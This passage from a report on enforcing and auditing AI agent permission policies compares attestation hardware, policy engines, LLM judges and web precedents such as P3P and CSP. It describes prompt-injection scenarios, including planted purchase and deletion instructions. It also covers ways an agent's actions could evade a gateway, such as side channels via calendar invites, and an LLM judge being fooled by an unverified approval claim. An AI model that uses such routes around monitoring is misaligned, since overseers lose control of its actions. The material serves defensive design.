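The best measurements of this overhead come from Omega, a research system described in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025). It was built on AMD processors and an NVIDIA graphics card with its own protected mode. Omega runs many agents inside one protected virtual machine, at the lowest of three privilege levels. The software that checks their actions runs at the middle level, and a small monitor that attests to everything else runs at the highest. Agents have no direct network access, so by design every message to a tool or another agent has to pass the check.

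Omega has its own policy language. Its rules can specify, for example, which tools an agent may call, with what arguments and how many times, or whether the user has to approve first. A compiler translates these rules into Rego, and Open Policy Agent evaluates them. Omega logs each decision in a form that exposes later changes, and returns the relevant part of the log to the user with the agent's answer.

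| Operation in Omega | Time |
|---|---|
| Attesting the platform | 8.3 s |
| Attesting the language model | 15.6 s |
| Attesting the agent | 1.6 s |
| Attesting a task's input and output | about 0.2 s |
| Checking one call against the policy | 39.8 ms |

The first three add up to about 25 seconds, but Omega can store and reuse most of that work. The policy check takes little time compared with the 1.67 seconds that a typical model request took. On average, each turn of an agent's work took 36% longer than in ordinary containers, the lightweight packages in which most cloud software runs, and 7% longer than in ordinary virtual machines. These averages leave out the time spent on attestation measurements. The prototype also lacked the separation into privilege levels, which Bodea and colleagues estimated would add a delay of no more than 0.03%. These delays would matter little for an agent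 that answers overnight complaints, but they might matter for one that starts hundreds of short-lived helpers.

### Recording why an agent acted

Neither TRACE nor Omega requires the agent to explain itself. In *The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems*, Sato (2026) proposes that an agent state its goal, the basis of its reasoning and its confidence before each action. A separate component would log the statement before applying the policy, and later compare the declared action with the one that took place. In the strictest of three versions, that component would run in attested hardware.

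Sato's text is an individual internet draft. Anyone may submit one to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF does not endorse such drafts, and they count only as work in progress. This one was due to expire in late November 2026.

The log would record what the agent declared and when, which could help an investigator, but the declaration might be false. Nobody verifies the confidence figure, and the comparison covers only the action. One of Sato's sample rules allows a payment if the agent declares that it is following an instruction. An agent that mistook a planted instruction for a real one would make that declaration, and the rule would allow the payment.

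### What a valid record leaves open

If the insurer's checks succeed, it has good evidence that a known gateway had loaded version 7 and reached the logged decisions, but not that version 7 is a good policy. In a scenario from Bodea and colleagues, a planted instruction tells a shopping agent that guitars must always be bought in pairs, and a rule is meant to allow only one purchase. As printed, the rule counts calls to `but_item`, apparently a misspelling of `buy_item`, so the count would stay at zero and the limit would never apply. This is probably a misprint, since the attack failed in their tests, but a company that deployed the rule as printed would still get a valid attestation for it.

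The record also covers only calls that reached the gateway, so it would not include mail sent by a program that the agent wrote itself. Omega's design prevents this by denying agents network access, and AgenTrust has an experimental sandbox for agents on Linux. Neither would help if Northgate ran a second copy of the agent with no gateway and handed over only the records from the first. The mail server is also outside the TEE, so the record, like Microsoft's audit trail, shows the verdict but not what the mail server did afterward. Siddique lists attestation of the tool server as future work.

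The insurer no longer has to trust Northgate's administrators, but it has to trust AMD or Intel, and the chip's firmware. Bodea and colleagues used a program for analysing security protocols to prove that a user who verifies Omega's report can trust that a genuine Omega system computed the result. The proof assumes that the processor's own attestation works, and Omega does not defend against physical attacks. Siddique acknowledges the same weakness and cites TEE.fail, an attack that used a device costing less than $1,000, placed between the processor and its memory, to extract attestation keys from fully updated AMD and Intel systems. Someone with such a key could sign a false statement that a piece of software had run.

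This weakness matters especially in audits, because the company being audited may have physical access to the server. If Northgate keeps the machine in its basement, attestation protects the insurer against a careless or dishonest administrator, but much less against a company determined to cheat. The same record is considerably stronger evidence if it comes from a cloud provider's machine that Northgate's staff cannot open.

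### Whether signed logs and site visits would be enough

Many deployments may not need special hardware. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source audit trail for agents, which a vendor runs but cannot edit and the customer can verify. It chains its entries by hash, as TRACE does. AgenTrust objects that whoever holds the signing key can rebuild the whole chain. A simple safeguard would be for Northgate to send the latest hash to its insurer every evening. It could then no longer rewrite an earlier day's entries without causing a mismatch. An individual draft by Emirdag on the IETF's document server gives the entire chain to a custodian independent of the company that runs the agent.

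These arrangements stop Northgate from changing its log later, but not from writing false entries. Hardware is worth using mainly when an outsider has to guard against that, for example when two companies that barely know each other let their agents exchange money or medical data. Microsoft measured less than a millisecond per policy check in ordinary software, but even Omega's 40 milliseconds would be negligible next to the model's response time. The larger difficulties are getting suitable machines, finding staff who understand attestation and depending on software that is still changing.

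A signed log with its hashes held elsewhere, plus an occasional visit from an inspector, is probably enough for a deployment like Northgate's. On the live server, the inspector could hash the policy and try the hidden-recipient test. Unannounced visits would be worth more, because Northgate could prepare for an announced one. The inspector could also compare the decision log with the mail server's list of sent messages. Any sent message without a matching "allow" bypassed the gateway, which a TRACE record alone would not reveal.

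## The view that fixed permission rules miss what matters

An inspector can hash the policy on Northgate's live server to confirm that version 7 is running, but this is of little use if version 7 is the wrong kind of rule. Version 7 checks only the addresses on an email, so whether it allows an email doesn't depend on what the agent read beforehand, what Northgate has to do after the email is sent, or what the text means. Critics of fixed permission rules have built a different remedy for each of these gaps.

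### When the harm is in the sequence

Suppose Northgate also lets its email agent open files. The agent sends a first draft of Monday's minutes to Ana, who works in sales. It then opens a spreadsheet of planned redundancies, which only the personnel department may read, and sends Ana the final minutes. The two emails use the same tool and go to the same internal address, and version 7 allows both. But the final minutes could contain names from the spreadsheet. Northgate could add a condition:

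```
rule internal-mail-only
  allow  send_email
  when   every address in to, cc and bcc
         has its domain in company_domains
  and    every recipient may open
         every restricted file read in this session
```

This rule allows the first draft and blocks the final version, because Ana may not open the spreadsheet.

The policy function from Kaptein and colleagues, which returns the probability that an action breaks a rule, can express this condition. For an organisation's policy number j, after i completed steps, they write it as:

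π_j(A, P_i, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

- **A**, the agent's identity, comes with a record of its registered purpose, risk class, owner and tools, and a hash of its definition.
- **P_i**, the path so far, holds a type, an input and an output for each step. The type is a call to a language model, a call to a tool or a delegation to another agent.
- **s\***, the proposed action, has a type and an input but no output yet.
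- **Σ**, the shared record, holds facts such as which agents have read which kinds of data.

Northgate's new rule needs P_i to identify the files the agent has opened and s\* to identify the recipients. Ordinary access control needs only A and the type of s\*. It returns 0 if that type of action is on the agent's list and 1 if it is not, so an agent allowed to open files and send email can do both in any order.

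A rule that uses P_i has to run while the agent works. Before the task starts, Northgate can't know whether the agent will open the spreadsheet, because the model chooses its steps as it goes. Northgate could take away the agent's access to files or to email, but that would also end the useful work. If Northgate waits until the task is over, it will find the leak in the log after Ana has read the email. The only time Northgate can both know whether the agent opened the spreadsheet and still stop the email is just before the email goes out. Kaptein and colleagues give eight example policies, and only three of them can run before the task begins. One of these checks that nobody has altered the agent's definition.

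Σ matters when the steps belong to different agents. A second Northgate agent might read the spreadsheet and save a summary in a shared folder, and the email agent might then send Ana a paragraph from it. The email agent never opened a restricted file, so its own path shows no violation. A rule could catch this only if the engine had recorded that the second agent read the spreadsheet and had linked that record to the summary.

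The weakest part of the model is the probability. One example policy scores any external message by dividing the highest sensitivity level the agent has touched by the top of the scale, so level 3 out of 4 gives 0.75. An auditor can reproduce that number, but nobody has shown that three in four such messages are violations. Kaptein and Khan work at Kyvvu, a company building an engine of this kind, and Kaptein and colleagues concede that Kyvvu's scores only indicate severity. The combined score for an action is 1 − ∏(1 − π_j), which is the chance that it breaks at least one policy if the policies are independent. Ten policies that each return 0.1 would combine to about 0.65, enough to block an action that no single policy rates as risky. For most purposes, yes-or-no rules on the path seem safer, and Kaptein and colleagues expect most real policies to take that form.

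Northgate's new rule blocks the final minutes even if they contain nothing from the spreadsheet, and it keeps blocking mail to Ana until the session ends. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) describes a more selective check. Its enforcement point records the sensitive values that agents have seen and where each came from, then looks for those values in outgoing data. This check would let harmless minutes through. It might also miss a paraphrase such as "about a tenth of the sales team", which repeats no stored value, or a figure that the agent saved in its long-term memory and emailed in a new session the next day.

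### Passing the history to an ordinary engine

Supporters of fixed rules can answer that none of this requires a new kind of engine. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) describes Open Policy Agent and Cedar, the two engines most proposals use, as judging each request at a single point in time. But the software around the engine can store the history and supply the relevant part with each request, as the snapshot in Microsoft's specification is meant to do. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), which translates written instructions into Cedar rules, calls Cedar "stateless by design" and notes that developers often pair it with a separate store of facts. The paper's own rules can't yet refer to an agent's earlier steps, but that feature is planned.

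Kaptein and colleagues strengthen this reply by pointing out that an engine rarely needs the whole path. A few running values are usually enough, such as the highest sensitivity level so far, whether a person has approved, and the number of steps. They say this gives exact results for all eight of their policies. Northgate would need only a list of the restricted files read in the session, and an auditor could then rerun the rule from the logged call and that list.

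The reply is weaker when several agents draw on the same budget or stock. Peng (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, describes a team that has spent 9 of its 10 credits for the day when two agents each ask to transfer 1 more. The software looks up the total and attaches "9 spent" to both requests. Based on that total, the engine correctly allows each transfer, and the team ends the day at 11 credits, one over its limit.

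Peng measured the effect by attempting 256 transfers against a budget with room for 50. When Cedar received the running total as part of each request, about 81 transfers went through on average. MasuGate, a prototype that keeps the check and the transfer together so that nothing can change in between, allowed exactly 50. One lock around the whole system also allowed 50, but when each transfer took 10 milliseconds, MasuGate completed about 64% more per second because unrelated transfers did not have to wait for one another.

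Human approval stretches the gap between the permission check and the action from milliseconds to hours. For example, a manager approves a purchase while there is money for it, other agents spend the money, and the purchase still goes ahead on the old approval. In a simulated purchasing department, Microsoft's toolkit completed about 72 orders per run, 59 of them valid. Its built-in limit on each agent's daily costs held every time, but every run ended with one team over its budget and one item oversold. Peng used scripts instead of language models and deliberately sent half the orders to the same few teams and items, so an ordinary company would probably see far fewer errors.

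The finding matters for audits even if the errors are rare. An auditor who reran the decisions on the two 1-credit transfers would enter "9 spent" each time, get "allow" both times and find nothing wrong. The auditor would discover the overspending only by adding up the completed transfers. An auditor who only reruns decisions can therefore confirm that the engine applied its rule correctly and still miss that the company broke it.

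### Duties that come with a permission

A verdict of "allow" can also be correct but leave out part of the rule. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) uses a policy language based on deontic logic, the logic of what one may, must and must not do. The paper applies this language to an agent that makes payments for a US bank.

| Type of rule | Example |
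|---|---|
| Prohibition | The agent may not make a high-value payment on its own |
| Permission | It may do so with an approval from the treasury authority that the policy names |
| Obligation | Once it has paid, it must file a report with FinCEN, the US financial-crime agency, within 15 days |
| Dispensation (waiver) | It need not file the report if the other party is legally exempt |

The policy also states which rule wins when two conflict. Here the permission overrides the prohibition, and the waiver overrides the duty to report. Because these priorities are rules themselves, an auditor can read them and ask who set them. Cedar's built-in rule is that a prohibition always wins.

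A plain allow-or-deny list returns "allow" for two approved payments, one to an ordinary business and one to an exempt business, even though the bank must file a report only on the first. The list cannot record this difference. An engineer could work around this, for example by adding a rule that blocks the agent's next payment until the log contains a filed report. Joshi and colleagues accept that such workarounds exist, but object that the policy's author has to build and connect them by hand. XACML, an older policy standard, can attach obligations to a verdict but doesn't track whether they are met.

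In AgenticRei, a prototype by Joshi and colleagues, the engine registers each duty with a deadline before the agent receives the result of its action. The agent receives the text of the duty with that result, so it can act on it. If the deadline passes, the software raises an alert. The engine guarantees only that the duty is issued, and the agent may still fail to file. The list of overdue duties is still useful to a regulator, because a log of verdicts does not contain one. Joshi and colleagues also plan to have the recipient return a signed receipt, which the engine would store with the duty.

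On a single machine, a decision took less than 10 milliseconds from start to finish, including the search for any duties. Most of that time went to sending the request to the engine and getting the answer back. Joshi and colleagues call these measurements preliminary, and the prototype only simulates the check on the signed approvals.

Mistakes are harder to see in a richer policy language. The text describes a reporting threshold, but the printed payments policy omits it, so every payment with treasury approval creates a duty to report. The printed rules also don't permit small payments without that approval, so the default would block them. These gaps may be simplifications to keep the example short. If not, specialists missed them, and a compliance officer would find them harder to spot in this notation than in Northgate's few lines. Joshi and colleagues say that writing such policies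 takes expertise in both governance and logic, and that their language still lacks a tool for finding conflicts before deployment.

### Rules that a second model judges

Some rules cannot be worded exactly. Northgate might want its agent never to send a customer anything that reads like an admission of liability, and no list of domains, files or duties captures that. *Google Adds a Safety Check That Reads Every AI Agent Action* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google released a preview of "semantic governance policies" on 20 November 2026. A company writes its rules in plain English, and a second language model judges each tool call that the agent's model proposes.

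Google Cloud's *semantic governance overview* describes the procedure. A gateway intercepts the model's response before it reaches the agent and sends the proposed call to the judge, along with the user's request, the conversation so far, the list of tools and the company's rules. The judge checks whether the call fits what the user asked for and complies with the rules. If the call fails either test, the gateway replaces it with a denial message. Nobody translates the rules into a formal language.

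Pogorelec (2026), in *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*, describes Google's example of an agent in a finance department. The agent's one rule is that quarterly results may go only to company addresses until they are officially announced. The judge allows an email to the company's controller and denies one to an outside investor. The agent then reads a planning document containing a hidden instruction to delete some drafts. The rule doesn't cover deletions, but the judge denies the call because the user never asked for it. A fixed rule could block the email to the investor. It would struggle to block the deletion, since deleting drafts is a normal part of this agent's job and only the user's request shows that this deletion is wrong.

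A judge could also solve the problem of Ana's minutes. It can check whether the email contains anything from the redundancies spreadsheet, even paraphrased, whereas Northgate's rule has to block everything.

Google's own advice on writing rules makes the gain look smaller. Google Cloud's *best practices* warn that the judge handles hard numbers better than words like "reasonable" or "expensive". One of the recommended rules limits new servers to two regions, bans two types of machine and sets a maximum of 72 hours. Open Policy Agent could check all of that with no risk of a misreading. Google advises against vague rules, which are the ones that most need a judge.

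A judge can also accept claims too readily. In another of Google's examples, a rule forbids marketing campaigns without a manager's explicit approval. The user types that a vice-president has approved the budget, and the judge accepts this as documented approval. It would presumably also accept the claim from an employee who had made it up. A fixed rule that checked the company's own records for the approval would be much harder to fool.

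### What an auditor can repeat

If Northgate used such a judge, its insurer could not rerun a decision and expect the same answer. A Google engineer quoted by Pogorelec says verdicts "may vary" and recommends a trial period in which the judge logs verdicts but blocks nothing. The sample log entry in Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* has a verdict, the tool's name, a one-sentence reason and a count of the text processed, but no field for the wording of the rule at the time or the version of the judging model. Northgate could keep dated copies of its rules, but Google runs the judge and could replace the model behind it.

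Some models' verdicts vary more than others'. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave five models a safety policy and records of agents' actions, and had them label each record safe or unsafe. They ran every case three times with identical text, at the setting that is supposed to remove randomness.

| Judge | Pairs of identical runs that disagreed | Further changes when exceptions moved to the front of the policy |
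|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | none |

The last column is more worrying for anyone comparing suppliers, because moving an exception does not change what a policy requires. Two companies with the same rule written in a different order could get different verdicts on the same act. GPT-5.6-sol, the only large model in the test, did not have this problem, so it may disappear as companies use stronger judges. The variation between identical runs did not shrink with the larger model. If 6.3% of verdicts change on a rerun, an auditor who reran 1,000 similar cases would get a different verdict in about 63. Verdicts on everyday tool calls are probably more stable, since Weng and colleagues drew half of their main sample from cases on which human labels differed.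 They also tested verdicts on whole records of behaviour, whereas Google's judge assesses one call at a time.

An evaluator can give consistent verdicts and still be wrong. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared several ways of scoring customer-service agents with human labels. None beat a program that always answered "compliant" at judging whether an agent had followed company policy. The human annotators agreed only 65% to 74% of the time, and their labels converged only after the researchers told them to consider outcomes alone. Much of the difficulty seems to come from the question itself, and a better model would not remove it.

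That is also the best defence of model judges. When Northgate's policy escalates an email, an employee decides, and nobody expects that employee to always give the same answer. Auditors already accept human judgement as evidence if they know who decided, on what information and how often such decisions are wrong. A model's verdicts could meet the same standard if the log recorded the full input, the exact rule and the model's version, none of which appears in Google's sample entry.

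### Exact rules beneath the judged ones

Supporters of fixed rules can also use a judge and apply a small set of exact rules first. At Northgate, version 7 would check the addresses, and only emails that passed would go to the judge. As long as both must allow an email before it is sent, a mistaken "allow" from the judge cannot release one to Otherfirm. Google Cloud recommends much the same arrangement, in which ordinary access controls stay in place and the judge adds further refusals.

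The two layers give an auditor different kinds of evidence. The auditor can rerun the exact rules on every logged call. For the judged rules, the auditor can draw a random sample, have people label it and calculate an error rate. *PROBE* (2026) did something similar for a travel-booking agent. Ordinary code checked rules such as the limit on passengers per booking, while a model judged four others, and two of the researchers labelled 208 cases by hand to test the model. An auditor would want labels from people with no stake in the result. One of the four rules required the agent to get the customer's explicit confirmation before changing a booking. The researchers later rewrote it as an exact check, so rules can move from the judged layer to the exact one as engineers find precise versions of them. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* recommends going through a policy clause by clause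 in this way and marking whatever remains open to interpretation.

Kaptein and colleagues suggest joining the layers by treating the judge's answer as one more step in the path. The software records the answer like any other step, and a fixed rule then acts on it. An auditor can't repeat the judgement but can repeat everything that followed from it. This seems the most sensible design for Northgate because it limits the loss of repeatability to rules like the one on admissions of liability, which have no exact version. For those rules, though, the layer beneath the judge offers no protection.

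### Purpose limits as a test

Purpose limitation, a rule in European data protection law, tests all of these approaches. An organisation that collects personal data for one purpose may not use it for another, incompatible one. Suppose a customer gives Northgate a phone number so that someone can call about a complaint, and the email agent later includes the number in a list for a colleague in marketing. The email may be unlawful even though every fixed rule described so far allows it, since the address is internal, the file is not restricted and the colleague is allowed to open it.

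In September 2026 the Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit organisation, began studying whether existing vocabularies can express such limits and whether software can enforce them on agents. The ODI's *Machine-readable governance* names three candidates. The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL) describes permissions, prohibitions and duties; the Data Privacy Vocabulary supplies standard terms for purposes and kinds of data; and the Financial Industry Business Ontology defines financial concepts. The ODI plans to work through realistic cases with practitioners and review existing methods, but the announcement contains no results.

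Writing the limit down is probably easier than deciding how to label each task. Northgate could label the phone number "complaint handling", label each task with its purpose, and have an ordinary engine compare the two. But if the agent declares its own purpose, the declaration may be false. If the employee who starts the task chooses the label, the check is exact but misses what the ODI calls purpose drift, in which data gradually comes to serve a new use as an agent combines and transforms it. A judge could look for drift, but the results would be less repeatable, as Weng and colleagues found. ODRL doesn't solve the problem either, since Joshi and colleagues point out that it can state a duty but doesn't define how software should enforce one.

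## The view that a shared format would reward paperwork

Some critics expect that a shared policy format would usually lead to what is commonly called checkbox adoption, in which organisations perfect the documents that outsiders reward without changing their conduct. For example, if a regulator asked Northgate to prove that it respects purpose limits, the company could label every task "complaint handling" and hand over a log in which all the labels match, while its agent behaved exactly as before.

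The argument has four premises. First, outsiders will reward a company for having a policy file, because a file is easier to check than an agent's behaviour. Second, a presentable file is easier to produce than a well-controlled agent. Third, many companies will therefore stop at the file. Fourth, a shared format makes this easier, since companies can copy each other's files and outsiders can check them off automatically. All four are empirical claims, and nobody seems to have tested them on agents. The conclusion that outsiders would be better off without the format also depends on a value judgement about how much false reassurance is worth accepting to make honest companies' files easier to read.

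### What courts and companies accepted as compliance

The best evidence that outsiders reward documents comes from US employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left employers unsure how to comply. They responded with anti-harassment policies, grievance procedures and equal-opportunity offices. Lauren Edelman, a scholar of law and sociology, studied how such measures can become symbolic compliance, which signals respect for the law whether or not it changes anything. For example, an equal-opportunity office might have no power over managers. Edelman's theory is that judges gradually come to treat employers' common practices as compliance.

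In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman, Krieger and colleagues tested the theory on 1,024 federal discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They looked for deference, where a judge treated the existence of a policy or procedure as evidence against discrimination without asking whether it worked. Deference became more common over time, rising in the appeals courts from nothing before 1980 to almost 30% of opinions by the mid-1990s.

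In the statistical model in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015), each employer measure that a judge accepted without examining it cut the employee's odds of even a partial victory by about two-thirds. A measure that the judge had examined and found adequate cut them by only slightly more. In one harassment case, under the employer's procedure, the employee was supposed to complain first to her supervisor, the man she was accusing. The court acknowledged this, but wrote that "any reasonable policy will do" and ruled for the employer.

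A judge who had already decided for the employer might have mentioned the policy afterwards as a justification. Krieger and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared opinions by the same judge, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. They also had no independent measure of whether discrimination had occurred, so the study is about what courts accepted, not how employers behaved. It is still a warning for anyone who plans to ask for agent policies, because an insurer that asked only whether an applicant had one would be making the same inference as those judges.

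Waldman's *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) found similar habits in companies' privacy work. In-house lawyers and privacy staff at three large US technology companies told Waldman that they often relied on checklists. A deputy general counsel said that many privacy risk programmes focused more on fines and lawsuits than on harm to consumers. Vendors sell ready-made policies and procedures. Waldman concedes that the same structures can help when a company takes them seriously, and that many companies do. The interviews show how paperwork can replace protection, but not how often it does.

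Documents can also change what an organisation pays attention to. Michael Power, a professor of accounting, argued in the 1990s that auditors had moved from examining results to examining systems of control. According to LSE, Power's university in London, organisations then introduced performance measures to make themselves "auditable". Northgate might similarly report how many emails its policy blocked each month, because the log supplies that number, and never count the complaints its agent answered wrongly.

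Writers on AI call the result audit-washing, which means using a weak audit to make a system look accountable. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* warns that a poor audit can distract from the harms it should uncover or even excuse them, according to Computer Weekly's *AI accountability held back by ‘audit-washing’ practices*. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that internal audits easily become "safety-washing" and that standards written by industry lack credibility. The objection to industry standards would apply to Microsoft's specification and to TRACE. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) calls the field "muddled and imprecise", so a company can presumably describe almost any review as an audit. These warnings are plausible, but the best counts of what organisations do with machine-readable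 policies come from the web.

### P3P, where nobody checked the declarations

In 2002 the World Wide Web Consortium published the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), which let a website declare in machine-readable form what it did with visitors' data. Along with each cookie, a site could send a compact policy made up of short codes called tokens. `TEL` meant that the site used data for telemarketing, and `NID` meant that it kept nothing that could identify the visitor.

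Microsoft's Internet Explorer browser gave sites a strong reason to send these tokens. By default, it rejected third-party cookies, such as those from advertisers, if they came without a compact policy or with one that did not meet its criteria. But it could not check whether the tokens were true.

*Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010) examined P3P compact policies from 33,139 websites. Scripts checked for tokens that did not exist, required tokens that were missing, and tokens that contradicted each other, and found errors on 11,176 sites, about 34%. Internet Explorer would have let 98% of the faulty policies through, because it looked only for certain bad combinations. Amazon's entire policy was `AMZN`, and Facebook's had been `HONK` a year earlier, neither of which is a P3P token.

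Some of the errors were typing mistakes. A few large hosts also inflated the total, and counting each domain's identical policies only once lowers the error rate to about 24%. But many sites had clearly copied a policy just to get their cookies accepted. The string `CAO PSA OUR`, which lacks required tokens, appeared 2,756 times. Leon and colleagues traced it to Microsoft's support website, which recommended it as a workaround for cookie blocking.

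Well-formed policies could also be false. A blog post offered a string that would get a cookie past any privacy setting, and 4,360 sites used it. The string passed all of Leon and colleagues' automatic checks. When they examined 30 of these sites by hand, they found no written privacy policy at 15, and the written policies at the other 15 did not properly match the tokens. A validator like Mavračić's could not have detected this kind of mismatch.

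### Content Security Policy, where browsers enforced weak rules

A P3P token only described what a site did, whereas a Content Security Policy (CSP) is a set of rules that a website sends with a page and the visitor's browser enforces. In that respect, a CSP resembles an agent's permission policy much more closely than P3P does. Its main use is to defend against cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a malicious program, or script, into a page so that other visitors' browsers run it. The policy might allow scripts from the site's own server and two named domains, and the browser would refuse any others.

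Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues (2016), in *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, searched a Google index of about 106 billion pages for Content Security Policies (CSPs). About 1.7 million hosts had one, but many policies were identical, so the researchers analysed each distinct policy once.

| Policies | Number | Share that an attacker could bypass |
|---|---|---|
| All distinct policies | 26,011 | 94.72% |
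| Enforced policies meant to limit scripts | 22,425 | 94.68% |
| The strictest of these, with no obvious loopholes | 2,437 | 51.05% |

Most of the failures were visible in the text of the policies. Of the policies meant to limit scripts, 87.63% contained the setting `unsafe-inline` without a safeguard to offset it. This setting lets the browser run any script written directly into the page, including one inserted by an attacker. Site owners had a practical reason to keep it, since removing it can mean rewriting large parts of a site.

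The strict policies failed in less obvious ways. A site might approve a well-known domain without knowing that one address there would take text from a request and return it as a script. An attacker could use that address to send malicious code through the approved domain. Of the 15 domains that sites approved most often, 14 had a weakness of this kind. The typical policy approved 12 domains, and Weichselbaum and colleagues could bypass 94.8% of the policies that approved that many.

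The problem persists. Web Almanac's *Security*, which covers 2025, found a CSP on 21.9% of sites, up from 18.5% a year earlier. Among policies with rules on scripts, 92% contained `unsafe-inline`. Browsers sometimes ignore that setting, such as when the policy also uses nonces, which are random codes that mark a site's own scripts. But only about 20% of the policies used nonces, so at least 72% had `unsafe-inline` without nonces. That 20% is still a big improvement on the Google study, where the share was below 1%.

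Report URI's *10 years of watching the web* gives a lower figure for June 2026, when 46.8% of 170,057 policies contained `unsafe-inline`. The two figures are not comparable because Report URI counted every policy, including those with no rules on scripts. The company sells policy monitoring, but it publishes its raw data, so others can check the count.

### False files and weak files

P3P and CSP failed in different ways, and an outsider needs a different method to detect each.

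| | False declaration | Weak policy |
|---|---|---|
| Example | A site sends `NID` but links its cookies to people's names | A site's policy lets the browser run any script in the page |
| Does the file match what happens? | No | Yes |
| How could an outsider find out? | By comparing the file with the conduct | By comparing the file with the harm it should prevent |
| Does running the published file prevent it? | Yes, as far as the rules go | No |

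If Northgate's policy engine runs the same file that the insurer receives, as an attestation or an inspector could confirm, the rules in that file cannot misdescribe what the engine does. This is a real advance on P3P. But Northgate could also run and publish this:

```
policy:   email-agent
version:  9
default:  allow
```

The policy is valid, the engine enforces it, the log could be complete, and Northgate has said nothing false. But the policy allows the agent to send anything to anyone.

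Few companies would publish something so blatant, but an agent policy can also share CSP's subtler weakness, which is approving something that can do more than the policy's author realised. Suppose Northgate keeps its strict email rule and adds a rule letting the agent create calendar events. If the calendar software emails every guest an invitation with a notes field, the agent can send Monday's minutes to Lee in the notes. A reviewer would see that outside email was still forbidden and might not know that the calendar sends email.

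Even when an engine runs the file, the parts it may never evaluate can still be false, such as the code `EUAA-AnnexIV-3` in a Policy Card or the label `clearance: internal` in a manifest. These parts work like P3P tokens. Mavračić's format has more of them than Microsoft's, so an auditor has more to verify.

### Minimum contents and automatic tests

Supporters of a shared format can reply that regulators or buyers should require minimum contents, as the US government has for SBOMs, the machine-readable lists of components in a piece of software. For agents, the minimum might include a default-deny rule and a check before every tool call. P3P also had required contents, and thousands of sites met them by copying a string from a blog. But if a policy is enforced, a company that copies a strict one will restrict its own agent, even if it didn't mean to change anything.

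Google provides the most encouraging evidence. Weichselbaum and colleagues proposed that sites replace lists of approved domains with nonces. The server puts a fresh random code, which an attacker cannot guess, in the policy and on each of its own scripts, and the browser runs only scripts that carry the code. Report URI's *Client-Side Security Reporting* credits Google's adoption of CSP with reducing cross-site scripting from 30% of its payments for reported vulnerabilities in 2018 to 4.1% in 2023. That share could also have fallen because Google paid more for other flaws or added other defences, and few companies have Google's engineers.

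Employment law also offers some support. Krieger and colleagues cite earlier research which found that agreements holding employers accountable for specific goals and timetables increased the number of women and minority managers, while diversity training and similar programmes did little. Minimum contents may therefore work better if they set a measurable result, such as no customer data leaving by email, than if they merely require a section on data protection.

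A related reply is that software can test policies for looseness. The Google study is good evidence for this, since the researchers' program checked 26,011 policies for `unsafe-inline`, missing rules on plug-ins, entries that approved any source, and approved domains with known weaknesses. Most of these checks required only the policy text. To find the weak domains, though, the researchers had to search Google's index, where they identified 194,908 domains with one kind of weakness and 101,330 with another.

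A similar program for agents would easily detect `default: allow`. To detect the problem with the calendar tool, it would need a catalogue of what each tool can do. Since companies choose their own tool names, someone might have to compile much of it separately for each company.

These studies also weaken the critics' case against a common format. The format attracted bad declarations, but outsiders could count them because the tokens were standardised. Leon and colleagues checked 33,139 sites this way, and they considered it impractical to read thousands of written privacy policies. Nobody seems to have published a similar count for agents, so it is unclear how many of their policies resemble version 7 and how many resemble version 9.

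Companies may adapt to tests once approval depends on passing them. Leon and colleagues expected sites to correct their tokens if Internet Explorer began rejecting faulty ones, but thought harder-to-detect errors might then become more common. Companies may also knowingly keep a weakness. Report URI explains that removing `unsafe-inline` without a full list of a site's scripts can break the site. Northgate would face a similar choice whenever a strict rule blocked a useful email.

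Some companies never turn enforcement on. Report URI found 398,597 sites with a DMARC record, a published instruction on how to treat email that forges the site's address. About 51% of those records were set to monitoring only. Northgate could do the same by leaving its gateway in advisory mode.

Strict defaults might achieve more than written requirements. Report URI found that protections spread fastest when browsers and hosting companies switched them on for everyone. For example, the number of sites in its survey that used encrypted connections rose from 62,043 in 2015 to 658,038 in 2026. If agent frameworks denied every tool call until somebody wrote a rule to allow it, a careless company would at least start with a strict policy.

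### Penalties and spot checks

P3P was never a proper test of whether penalties for misstatement would remedy false files. In 2002 regulators from several countries agreed that a P3P policy was legally binding. The US Federal Trade Commission had acted against companies over deceptive written privacy policies and appeared to have the same power over machine-readable ones, but by 2010 it had not used that power. Leon and colleagues reasonably argue that users will be unable to rely on such policies unless regulators act, but their data only show what happened without enforcement.

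A penalty for misstatement would not apply to version 9, because Northgate described its policy accurately. To punish a weak policy, a regulator would first have to specify what the policy must prevent.

Spot checks can address both faults if the inspector reads the policy itself. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, had given its seal to 391 of the sites that sent compact policies. Of these, 134 (34%) had errors in their compact policies, the same share as in the whole sample. Leon and colleagues infer that TRUSTe did not review the tokens before issuing a seal. A certificate for an agent would be equally uninformative about the agent's policy if the certifier had not read it.

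Some courts did look more closely. Krieger and colleagues describe a case in which an employer said it had denied a woman a promotion under its rule against employing relatives, because her husband also worked there. The court found that the employer had not applied the rule to many men whose wives worked for the company. It also noted that the promotion would not have broken the rule as written, and ruled for the employee. The court's scrutiny exposed the problem only after the woman had been denied the promotion, and the study did not measure whether employers behave better when they expect such scrutiny.

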